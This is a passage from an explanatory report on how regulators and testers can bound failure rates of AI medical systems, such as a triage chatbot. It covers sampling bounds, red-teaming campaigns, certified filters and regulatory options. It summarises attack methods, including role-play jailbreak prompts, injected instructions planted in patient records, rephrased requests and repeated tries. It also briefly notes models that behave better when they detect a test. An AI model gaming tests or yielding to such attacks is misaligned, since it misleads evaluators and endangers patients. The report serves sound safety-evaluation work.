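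But the highest of 1,000 such scores will usually be about 0.36, so the check in step 3 provides almost no evidence about the shape of the curve near 0.50. If one copy in 100,000 hits a weak spot and scores 0.90, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such copy. The calculation would still give a failure rate of about one in a billion, although the true rate would be 10,000 times higher. Even if the bell curve is correct, a standard deviation of 0.055 instead of 0.05 makes failures about 25 times as likely.

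Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and certify an unsafe system. They also cite two comparisons in which RoMA was accurate. On aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons (the units that make up a network), its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. In a test of spelling errors on language models, its estimates of the share of altered inputs that were harmless were 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with true figures of 94.61% and 93.84%. These errors of at most 0.17 percentage points are small relative to the failure rate of about 6%, but would be far too large for certifying a limit of one in a billion.

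#### When the bell curve does not fit

The scores in the spelling test often failed the check for a normal distribution, even after rescaling. The estimates happened to be accurate, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest two ways to proceed.

The developer can narrow the operating domain until the scores fit a bell curve, and state which inputs the certificate leaves out. For language models, this might mean testing with word changes that preserve meaning instead of random spelling errors. The new certificate would then not cover the spelling errors that patients will still make when using a triage chatbot, and an attacker can deliberately use any input the developer has excluded. If the developer tries several domains and reports the one that fits, the fit may also be due to chance.

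The alternative is to check every possible input in a limited domain. This doesn't require assuming a normal distribution, but the work grows exponentially, and Levy and Perl consider it impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

The margin of error creates a further difficulty. Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, a figure from aviation. They note that Hoeffding's inequality allows a developer to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't carry out the calculation. If t is the margin and the confidence level is 99%, the inequality requires

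n ≥ ln(100)/(2t²).

A margin of one in a billion per image would require about 2.3 × 10^18 images. With 10,000 images, the margin alone is about 1.5%. The braking example illustrates the procedure but includes no measured certificate, so it does not show that the method can reach the aviation standard. But the proposal to set the failure limit publicly and in advance does not depend on RoMA, so a regulator could combine it with the simpler bounds for clean results.

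### Harmful replies to a single prompt

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a complete reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A tester who can see these probabilities can add up the probabilities of the harmful replies instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample.

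*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of possible replies. The program repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply by one token. When a reply is complete, an automatic judge classifies it as acceptable or harmful. At any point, the total probability is divided among acceptable replies, harmful replies and replies that the program has not yet resolved.

Suppose a patient asks the triage chatbot whether chest tightness is just anxiety. The program finds acceptable replies with a total probability of 70% and harmful ones totaling 4%, which leaves 26% unresolved. The chance of a harmful reply is then between 4% and 30%. These limits have no confidence level because they come from adding known probabilities, and they are correct whenever the program stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the program uses the fewest runs of the model to resolve every reply above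 a chosen probability if it extends the most probable reply first.

The method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial suppliers do not provide. The judge must also give the same verdict every time it reads the same reply, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the limits.

#### Short replies and long ones

The experiments tested five models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for three kinds of failure: revealing private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Replies were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. Wadhwa and colleagues classed a prompt as risky if the chance of a harmful reply was above 10%, and as safe if it was at most 10%. On the code task, the program could not classify 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts, depending on the model. Each prompt in the code and toxicity tasks took about two minutes.

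A triage chatbot may write several hundred tokens, and the number of possible replies grows with each token. A manufacturer could simplify the problem by having the chatbot choose one of the four triage actions before it explains its advice. If each action has its own token and the software allows no other choice, a single run of the model gives the exact probability of each action. The explanation could still contradict the action, so it would need a separate test.

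When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, judging the reasoning alone would not be enough. In the code task, Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the reasoning contained a secure draft. The final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another.

#### Is sampling really so much worse?

On the toxicity task, the tree method found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method, with fewer runs of the model. But the sampling method was also designed to give limits with no statistical error. It added up the probabilities of the different replies it drew, and the total rose slowly because each long reply is very unlikely.

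Ordinary sampling, which counts how often harmful replies appear, can identify a very risky prompt quickly. If a tester draws two replies and both are harmful, a harmful rate of 10% or less is already implausible, because it would produce that result at most 1% of the time. The comparison therefore shows the effect of demanding certainty more than a general weakness of sampling. The tree method is more useful for finding harmful replies too rare to appear in a small sample.

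Nazeri and colleagues search for these rare replies, using a model's internal state to guide the search towards harmful text. They then add up the exact probabilities of the harmful replies they find, which gives a lower bound on the chance of harm. If the guidance is poor, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it is still correct.

In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful replies and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the chance of one at the highest temperature. The guided search showed that the chance was at least 0.00004%. This disproved the claim that the model never gives a harmful reply, but left a wide range of possible rates. In another case, the search found a rare opening fragment that the model continued with harmful text.

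The method assumes that once the beginning of a reply is harmful, nothing later can correct it. This makes sense for a list of dangerous ingredients but not for much medical advice. "Rest at home" may be acceptable when the next sentence tells the patient to call an ambulance if the pain continues. It is also impossible to tell whether a reply omits something important until it ends. Wadhwa and colleagues' method can handle both cases because its judge reads complete replies, but only if the replies are short enough to explore.

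The judge in the explosives experiment searched for words on a list. A triage judge that searched for "stay at home" would wrongly reject "do not stay at home".

### From one prompt to a source of prompts

A tester can extend these results to a stated source of prompts by drawing prompts from it independently, analysing each one and counting how many are risky. The tester can then use this count to calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole source. Nazeri and colleagues left this step to future work, but Wadhwa and colleagues carried it out with 300 prompts per task. Their source combined 32 or 50 basic requests per task with a bank of adversarial instructions, including fictional roles that encourage a model to ignore its safeguards.

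For every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts were risky, with 95% confidence. On the code task, this lower bound was at least 27% for every model and 46% for the largest, Llama 3.3. On toxicity, it ranged from 14% to about 90% across models.

These figures are minimums, so they can justify rejecting a model but not approving one. For approval, a regulator would count only the prompts that the program showed to be safe. The best result on toxicity was 142 safe prompts out of 300, which supports the claim that a little over 40% of the source is safe. A prompt counts as safe here even if up to 10% of the model's replies to it are harmful.

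A simpler test would draw one reply to each prompt and apply the rule of three, with no need for access to token probabilities. But finding no harmful replies to 1,000 prompts is compatible with a chatbot that gives a harmful reply 10% of the time on 3% of prompts. An attacker who finds one of those prompts and sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, if the tries are independent. Analysing each prompt separately can reveal this risk, which an average across prompts hides.

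Both results hold only for the stated source. If a hospital draws randomly from a fixed list of combinations, the bound is valid for that list, even when its combinations reuse a few basic requests.

### Certificates for filters

A manufacturer can place a filter in front of a chatbot to block suspicious messages, or after it to block harmful replies. A filter makes only one decision, to block or allow, so it is easier to analyse than a model that writes free text.

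Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, analysed three filters that they had trained on top of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. Each model turns a message into a long list of numbers. The filter's last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and blocks the message if the total is high enough. Kezins and colleagues collected these lists for 10,000 toxic messages and drew a mathematical box around them. If the box allows the i-th number to range from lᵢ to uᵢ, with weight wᵢ and a constant b, the lowest possible total is

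Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b, summing over all i.

If even this total is high enough, the filter blocks everything in the box. No filter passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. A box can contain combinations of numbers that no real message produces, so a failed check does not always mean an attacker could exploit the gap. In this case, however, some of the original toxic messages had already received very low scores, so running the filters on them revealed the problem without a formal proof.

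#### Measured coverage

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped clusters to the toxic messages and calculated each filter's coverage, the share of the fitted distribution it would block. They tried two thresholds for each filter, one that balanced the two kinds of error and a stricter one that blocked every toxic message in a small evaluation set.

| Filter built on | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, stricter threshold | Harmless messages blocked, stricter threshold |
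|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 | 80% | 80% | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 59 of 100 |

The two thresholds were identical for Llama 3.1. The other two filters had high coverage but blocked most harmless messages, which would make a triage service of little use.

Coverage describes the fitted clusters and may differ from the share of real attacks that a filter blocks. The Llama filter caught all 100 toxic messages in the evaluation set, yet its coverage was only 80%. The fit ignored relationships between the numbers, so it may be poor. However, the 100 messages had also helped to set the threshold, so they are not an independent test. The analysis covers only the filter's last step. An attacker could word a message so that the language model places it far outside the clusters.

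#### Limiting the share of missed attacks

A more direct certificate puts an upper limit on the share of attacks that get through. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* uses a general-purpose language model as the filter and searches for the best instructions for it. One version writes 20 sets of instructions, calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound on the missed-attack rate for each, and discards any whose bound is too high. From the rest, it picks the set that lets through the most harmless messages. Another version uses the test results to write better instructions, but restricts how much it learns from the certification data so that the guarantee remains valid.

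In tests of prompt injection, the targets were missed-attack rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, at 90% confidence. Every certified set of instructions met its target on separate test data. The first version could not certify any instructions in four of the 12 settings, while the second certified some in all 12.

One of the data sets contains instructions hidden in outside documents, like a sentence that a third party might plant in a patient's record. Using the newer of two language models and a target of 10%, the second version missed 1% of these attacks and let through 78% of harmless inputs. With a target of 30%, it missed 18% of the attacks and let through 89% of harmless inputs.

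These targets are loose for a medical product, and tighter ones need many more examples. If 20 sets of instructions split a 10% error allowance equally, a set that misses no attacks in testing needs 51 examples to certify a miss rate of at most 10%, 528 for 1%, and 5,296 for 0.1%. The examples must also resemble future attacks.

The certificate does not cover an attacker who keeps trying variations. In an experiment that allowed up to 100 tries per attack, the second version with the 10% target missed at most 7%, while instructions from two ordinary optimisation methods missed 80%. However, the older language model used in this experiment let through only 58% of harmless inputs under the certified instructions, so some of its resistance may come from blocking so many inputs.

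### Guarantees from small medical data sets

Hospitals often have few labelled images of a condition, so methods whose guarantees hold for any sample size are attractive. One such method, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) accept that this guarantee holds for any number of calibration images, but argue that its practical value depends heavily on that number. They support this with a test on medical images.

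The standard procedure shows why. For each of n calibration images, the tester records how little confidence the classifier had in the right label. The tester sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

⌈0.95(n + 1)⌉

as a cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the system returns every label that falls within the cut-off. With 18 images, the formula asks for the 19th value, which does not exist, so the system has to return every possible label. The answer "malignant or harmless" is always right but does not help a doctor.

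With 19 images the system can give more specific answers, but the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that hospitals might collect. If many hospitals each used 19 images, about one in 20 would get a system whose answers included the right label less than 85% of the time. With 999 images each, that 85% threshold would be about 94%.

The same distinction applies to PROSAC. With a 10% limit and an allowed error of 5%, no classifier can pass on 28 images, even if every attack fails. With 29 images, a classifier passes only if every attack fails, so one that the attack fools on 5% of images would pass 23% of the time. With 1,000 images, that same classifier would almost always pass under any one combination of settings.

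The conformal guarantee does not cover the dermatologist's altered photograph, however large the calibration set, because the photograph comes from a different source than the calibration data. Among the studies in the table below, only the work by Kladny and colleagues used clinical data, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the tests on its own patients' images or messages.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Trials in the study | Clinical data? |
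|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSAC (Feng and colleagues) | At most a 5% chance of passing a classifier that the named attack fools on more than 10% of images | Fixed attack and size of change; independent images from the intended population | 1,000 images, attacked under many settings | No, everyday photographs |
| RoMA and gRoMA (Levy and Perl) | Upper limit on the failure rate under random changes | Scores follow a bell curve; the sample represents the operating domain | No measured certificate | No |
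| BEAVER, one prompt (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Upper and lower limits on the chance of a harmful reply, with no sampling error | Access to token probabilities; consistent judge; short replies | Up to 500 or 2,500 runs of the model per prompt | No |
| BEAVER, many prompts (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Minimum share of risky prompts, at 95% confidence | Prompts drawn independently from a stated source | 300 prompts per task | No |
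| Guided search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Lower limit on the chance of a harmful reply to one prompt, with no sampling error | Access to the model's internals; later text cannot undo harm | 1,000 tokens per experiment and setting | No |
| Filter coverage (Kezins and colleagues) | Share of a fitted distribution of harmful messages that the filter blocks | Fitted clusters describe harmful messages; covers the last step only | 10,000 toxic messages | No |
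| Certified filter instructions (*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*) | Missed-attack rate of at most 10%, 20% or 30%, at 90% confidence | Future attacks come from the same source as the examples | 20 sets of instructions, or up to 20 rounds of rewriting | No |
| Conformal prediction (Kladny and colleagues) | Set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability | New images come from the same source as the calibration images | Valid for any number, but less useful for small ones | Yes, medical images |

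## Can red teaming make a small test budget go further?

Red teaming finds failures with far fewer trials than random sampling, because human or automated testers can use each answer to aim the next prompt at a likely weakness. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often the same search would find a failure in an unsafe system and in an acceptable one. Importance sampling and extrapolation can estimate the rates of failures too rare for a small random sample to measure, but both rely on assumptions that a new kind of attack would break.

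### Why a directed search finds failures faster

If a triage chatbot fails on one prompt in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A directed search can find failures with fewer prompts because failures tend to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave language models many versions of the same school maths problems, with different names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A tester who notices this can run more versions with 2/7 and soon find dozens of failures.

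Small changes in wording can also greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had about a one in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama 3.1, while a rewrite with nearly the same meaning had a 28% chance. A red team that rephrases refused requests can therefore find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss.

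Like penetration testing, however, red teaming doesn't produce a failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search may find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice, or miss common ones because it explores the wrong kind of input. Finding very rare failures is less misleading when the concern is security, since an attacker could run the same search.

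Even a single confirmed failure is strong evidence that the system can fail in that way. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence by the chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 1%, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system has this weakness by 100.

### How much is a clean campaign worth?

A campaign is one complete red-teaming exercise, from the first prompt to the last. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. Kaur measures the evidence from a campaign that finds nothing as

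κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|.

The unit is the bit. One bit of evidence halves the odds that the system is unsafe, and two bits quarter them.

Kaur's examples use illustrative values rather than data from real campaigns. In the first, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so an unsafe system passes a campaign 10% of the time and an acceptable one passes 90% of the time. This makes κ log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. After one clean campaign, a regulator who began with even odds would put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%. With a fixed list of prompts, matching that evidence would take about 4,400 clean results if the unsafe system failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000.

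If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the unsafe system still passes 10% of the time, but the acceptable one passes only 15% of the time. A clean campaign then provides 0.58 bits of evidence, and the regulator's estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%. Five independent clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits in total, less than one campaign in the first example. If q₀ were 0.9, both systems would pass 10% of the time, and a clean campaign would provide no evidence.

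Medical chatbots may be closer to the second example. Red teams have found failures in nearly every medical language model they have tested, so they might well find some in an acceptable chatbot too. Testers can lower q₀ by counting only failures that an acceptable chatbot should almost never produce, such as telling a patient with symptoms of a heart attack to stay at home. But this stricter definition may also lower q₁, so testers would need to measure both again.

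### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

Kaur counts 100 prompts as one trial if an expert bases each on the system's previous answer. If the expert never thinks of a type of attack, such as role-play, none of the 100 will test it.

A second trial starts again with a different expert, or with different random choices if software runs the search, and uses nothing learned in the first. Counting each prompt as a separate trial would exaggerate the evidence in the tester's favour.

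The methods for clean results then apply to campaigns instead of prompts. If 20 independent campaigns find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that a campaign of that kind succeeds at most 14% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 clean campaigns, or more than a year of work for one expert if each campaign takes a week. Campaigns may also be less independent than they look, because experts who have read the same papers tend to try the same attacks.

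### Positive controls

A red-teaming campaign that finds no failures might only show that the red team was weak. Laboratories that test blood for a virus check for a similar problem by also testing a sample known to contain the virus. If that sample comes back negative, the test is not working. The tester can likewise run the red team on a system known to be unsafe, as a positive control, and measure q₁ directly.

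A manufacturer could train a copy of its triage chatbot to give false reassurance in certain conversations, then ask red teams to examine both versions without telling them which is which. If ten independent campaigns all find the planted failure, the tester can be 95% confident that q₁ is at least 74%. If one of the ten misses it, this lower limit drops to 61%. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their red teams find the planted failures.

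Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. A cautious calculation needs only an upper limit on q₀, since a higher q₀ makes a clean campaign weaker evidence.

The planted failure also needs to be about as hard to find as the failures that worry the regulator. A team that finds a crude fault nine times out of ten might still have almost no chance of finding a subtle one. No practical search will find a backdoor protected by a digital signature. Kaur adds that some models behave better when they detect a test. If the chatbot does this and the control does not, the measured q₁ is too high and the clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

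### When are attack success rates comparable?

A manufacturer may want to show that its chatbot resists attacks better than a competitor's. The usual evidence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound, like a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

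Their first condition for a valid comparison is that the two rates measure the same kind of quantity. In one study they examined, a new attack on Llama 2 had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older attack. But the new attack's result for each request was chosen from 392 answers, while the older attack had only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

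Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unaltered requests to a version of Llama 2, collected 50 answers to each, and obtained at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported a success rate of 88% for the best of 17 specialised attacks on that model. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but repeated asking may explain much of the apparent success of some sophisticated attacks.

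The two success rates of about 94% in the medical studies described earlier have the same problem, because one study allowed up to five rounds of alterations per exam question, while the other counted single conversations with an injected instruction. Counting the best of many tries is reasonable for a chatbot that lets patients ask as often as they like, as long as the manufacturer states the number of tries and uses the same number for every system.

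The second condition is that the prompts and the judge measure what they are supposed to. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a chatbot can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. A high attack success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a chatbot is unsafe.

Judges can also make one system look safer than another. Let α be the true success rate, s the share of successful attacks that the judge detects, and f the share of unsuccessful ones that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

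sα + f(1 − α).

Suppose attacks on two chatbots each succeed 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. If it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes for the first chatbot, the measured success rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second, the measured rate is 60%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this distortion, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of error separately for each system and each attack.

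They also recommend defining, before the test, what counts as a success, where the requests come from, and what the attacker may do. These requirements apply to rates that people intend to compare. A red team that only wants to find failures can do useful work without meeting them.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines a directed search with a measurable failure rate. The tester deliberately draws more prompts of the kind that seem likely to fail, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the probability of prompt x under the test distribution and Q(x) is its probability under the tester's altered distribution, the estimated failure rate from n prompts is

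(1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), summing over all n prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses role-play, and the triage chatbot fails on a tenth of these and never otherwise. Its failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who suspects role-play draws half of 1,000 prompts from that group, which makes each role-play prompt 5,000 times as likely as before. Each failure therefore counts as 1/5,000. About 50 of the prompts fail, and the estimate is

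(50 × 1/5,000)/1,000 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Random sampling would need about five million prompts to be equally precise.

Kim and colleagues developed a program that learns which prompts to favour. It tries a batch, identifies which names and numbers appear in the failures, draws more of those, and repeats. On one maths problem this needed 156 times fewer trials than random sampling for the same precision, and on another about 16 times fewer. If a batch contains no failures, though, the program can't learn from it and keeps sampling prompts as before.

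The extra assumption is that the altered distribution gives every important kind of failure a reasonable chance of appearing. In the example, suppose the chatbot also fails on one in 10,000 of the ordinary prompts because of a style of attack that the tester has not considered. The 500 or so ordinary prompts in the sample have a 95% chance of including no such failure. The tester would then still report a rate of about one in 100,000, although the true rate is 11 times as high. For the ordinary prompts, 500 clean results show only that the failure rate is at most 0.60%.

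#### Rare answers to a single request

Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal state as it writes, adding a pattern associated with harmful answers. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model is to give it, compared with the unsafe version. With 500 samples, they could estimate the chance of a harmful answer when it was around one in 10,000. Across their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

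The method requires access to the model's internals, which a manufacturer that builds on another company's model may not have. The unsafe version must also produce the same kinds of harm as the original. If the unsafe version readily gives instructions for crimes but rarely gives false reassurance about chest pain, a small sample may miss the failure that matters most to a triage service. Rewording a request can also change the risk so much that an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk of another.

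*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. Like Parulekar and Liu's method, it raises a threshold in stages, but it selects prompts by how bad their answers are instead of selecting internal states. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often 12 models would give extremely long answers, and how often ten of those models would give extremely repetitive ones. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution based on another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues warn that the estimates do not measure how often failures would happen in real use.

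### Forecasting from near misses

A chatbot can answer every test prompt safely even though some prompts were more likely than others to get a harmful answer. One might have a one in a million chance and another a one in 10,000 chance. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these chances to forecast how likely the worst prompt will be to get a harmful answer once a model receives many more prompts than the testers tried.

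They first estimate p, the chance of a harmful answer, for each test prompt. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend it to rarer prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Looking at ten times as many prompts then shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

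| Number of prompts | Approximate chance of a harmful answer to the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. That chance is quick to calculate, but it leaves out other harmful answers.

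Angell and colleagues also reported good forecasts, using 30% of their rewritten requests to predict the worst of the other 70%. This was an easier test because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and contained rewrites of the same original requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got much less reassuring results with real users' messages. They took messages marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all 11 models. They note that the forecast assumes that the scores continue along a straight line and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures later.

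They deliberately broke the second assumption in an experiment with a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line therefore described only the weaker attacks, and the forecast for the larger set was far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This training reduced the squared error of the password forecast by a factor of about 60. But it used examples of the attacks that would appear later, and they did not test an unanticipated attack. They also warn that a model trained to lower its risk scores might lower them without becoming safer.

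Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model, and they leave uncertainty estimates for their forecasts to future work. Suppose patients discover that the triage chatbot recommends rest at home 90% of the time if they describe their symptoms as a scene from a television drama. If no test prompt used this trick, the forecast in the table for the worst of 100,000 prompts would still be a chance of one in 60. Testing more prompts of the old kinds would make the line more precise but would not reveal the new attack.

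## What could an approval rest on besides test results?

An approval can also rest on limits built into the product, clinicians who check its output, and monitoring after release. These measures can reduce the harm from attacks no tester thought of, although each can fail and there is little medical evidence for them. How much they must achieve depends on what testing can establish, which writers on AI regulation disagree about.

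### A narrow claim and a stated failure rate

Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs beforehand, so a test can support an approval without showing that the system is safe in general. For the triage chatbot, the claim might be that it gives dangerous advice on at most 0.3% of the messages that one clinic's patients send. A thousand independent prompts without a failure would support this claim, and doctors, patients and regulators could argue openly about whether 0.3% is low enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, accepts part of this approach. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, and using that ranking to decide how much evidence to expect.

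Such a test can reject a bad system. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed four public chatbots' answers to 222 ordinary medical questions and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe. A chatbot that fails 5% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing all of 100 independent prompts.

The main danger is that people will read a narrow claim as a broad one. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay published by the US advocacy group Committee for Justice, Depp warns that companies would advertise a certificate as proof of safety and that jurors might mistake it for a government guarantee. The 0.3% figure also does not cover messages an attacker chooses.

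### No assurance without a theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) reject this use of testing in *Beyond Benchmarks: On The False Promise of AI Regulation* (unrelated to the preprint by Pan and colleagues with the same main title). They argue that a test can predict later behaviour only if a causal theory connects the two. We know from physics that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because the forces will be smaller. Drug trials rely on similar knowledge, such as how a patient's weight affects the right dose.

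They say deep learning has no such theory. They imagine a test for a talking toy in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using it. They conclude that nobody can know whether a test set of any size indicates how a model will behave later. They would therefore require a human to oversee and take responsibility for every decision in uses where a malfunction would be too dangerous, such as medical devices, however well the model did in tests. Lower-risk products would carry warning labels.

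This conclusion is too strong for ordinary use. If testers draw prompts at random from the same source as future prompts, the upper confidence bound holds however the model produces its answers. The toy's trick works because somebody wrote the test by hand. A large random sample of children's requests would include dangerous ones without the word "help" about as often as later use does. Stanovsky and colleagues also object that developers keep changing a model until it passes, but testers can address this by using new prompts and disclosing earlier attempts. Depp adds that drug trial results are useful even when nobody fully understands how the drug works. Stanovsky and colleagues answer that when a drug causes harm, scientists correct their theory, but deep learning has no such theory.

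Their argument is much more convincing when there is an attacker, because random sampling no longer connects the test to later use, so something else has to. For small changes to an image, a certified radius provides that connection. A radius of 0.5 covers every smaller change to that image, just as the crash test covers lower speeds, but nobody has an equivalent for conversations about chest pain.

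### Continuing assurance

Depp wants testing to guide constant correction instead of leading to a single verdict. His model is drug manufacturing, where testing samples of the finished product cannot detect every variation in materials, temperature or contamination. The FDA therefore expects manufacturers to design a sound process, show that it works, and keep checking it once commercial production begins. He also argues that much of the knowledge about AI safety doesn't exist until people use a system in many different settings. His essay concerns AI in general, and he opposes requiring developers to get government permission before release.

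*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the US policy think tank Paragon Health Institute, would keep review before approval but argues that it is not enough. It proposes two additions for devices that give varying outputs and could seriously harm patients. Manufacturers would rerun their original tests at gradually longer intervals, and hospitals would submit summaries of errors and near misses to a shared registry.

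Support for continuing assurance also comes from people who want more regulation. In September 2026, an independent commission gave the UK government 44 recommendations on AI in healthcare, many of them about oversight after approval. The government accepted them all on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). A full plan is due by spring 2027, according to Agência Brasil's *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), but the law has not yet changed.

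Finding faults after release exposes the first patients to harm. Stanovsky and colleagues cite thalidomide, which harmed thousands of infants before the United States required stricter drug trials. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of roughly 1,000 AI devices in which most of the recalled products from public companies had no clinical testing. Many of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Faults do come to light after release, then, but earlier testing might have spared some patients.

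Continuing assurance is also expensive. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that FDA's version of it favours established companies and concentrates the market. Depp makes the same complaint about licences before release, so cost is not a clear reason to prefer either approach.

### Are drugs and doctors any different?

Regulators approve drugs after trials on a limited number of patients, knowing that some side effects are too rare to have appeared. This is a good argument against demanding certainty from AI. But few AI devices have evidence of that quality. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared.

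The comparison also fails when someone is looking for errors. A side effect that affects one patient in 100,000 will probably stay about that rare if similar patients take the drug the same way. A prompt that makes a chatbot fail can go from one message in 100,000 to one in 100 within days if somebody posts it online. People misuse drugs too, but a prescriber usually controls their access. US law recognises this role through the learned intermediary rule, which generally lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by informing the clinician. Depp points out that many AI tools reach users without such a professional.

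Doctors may be a closer comparison, since nobody can fully inspect a doctor's reasoning either. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) bases its proposals for healthcare AI on three safeguards for human practitioners: professional codes, long training and continuing supervision. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* describes a proposal by Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter to license clinical AI, with a new federal office to oversee it. The FDA's competency-based approach also draws on the comparison with doctors.

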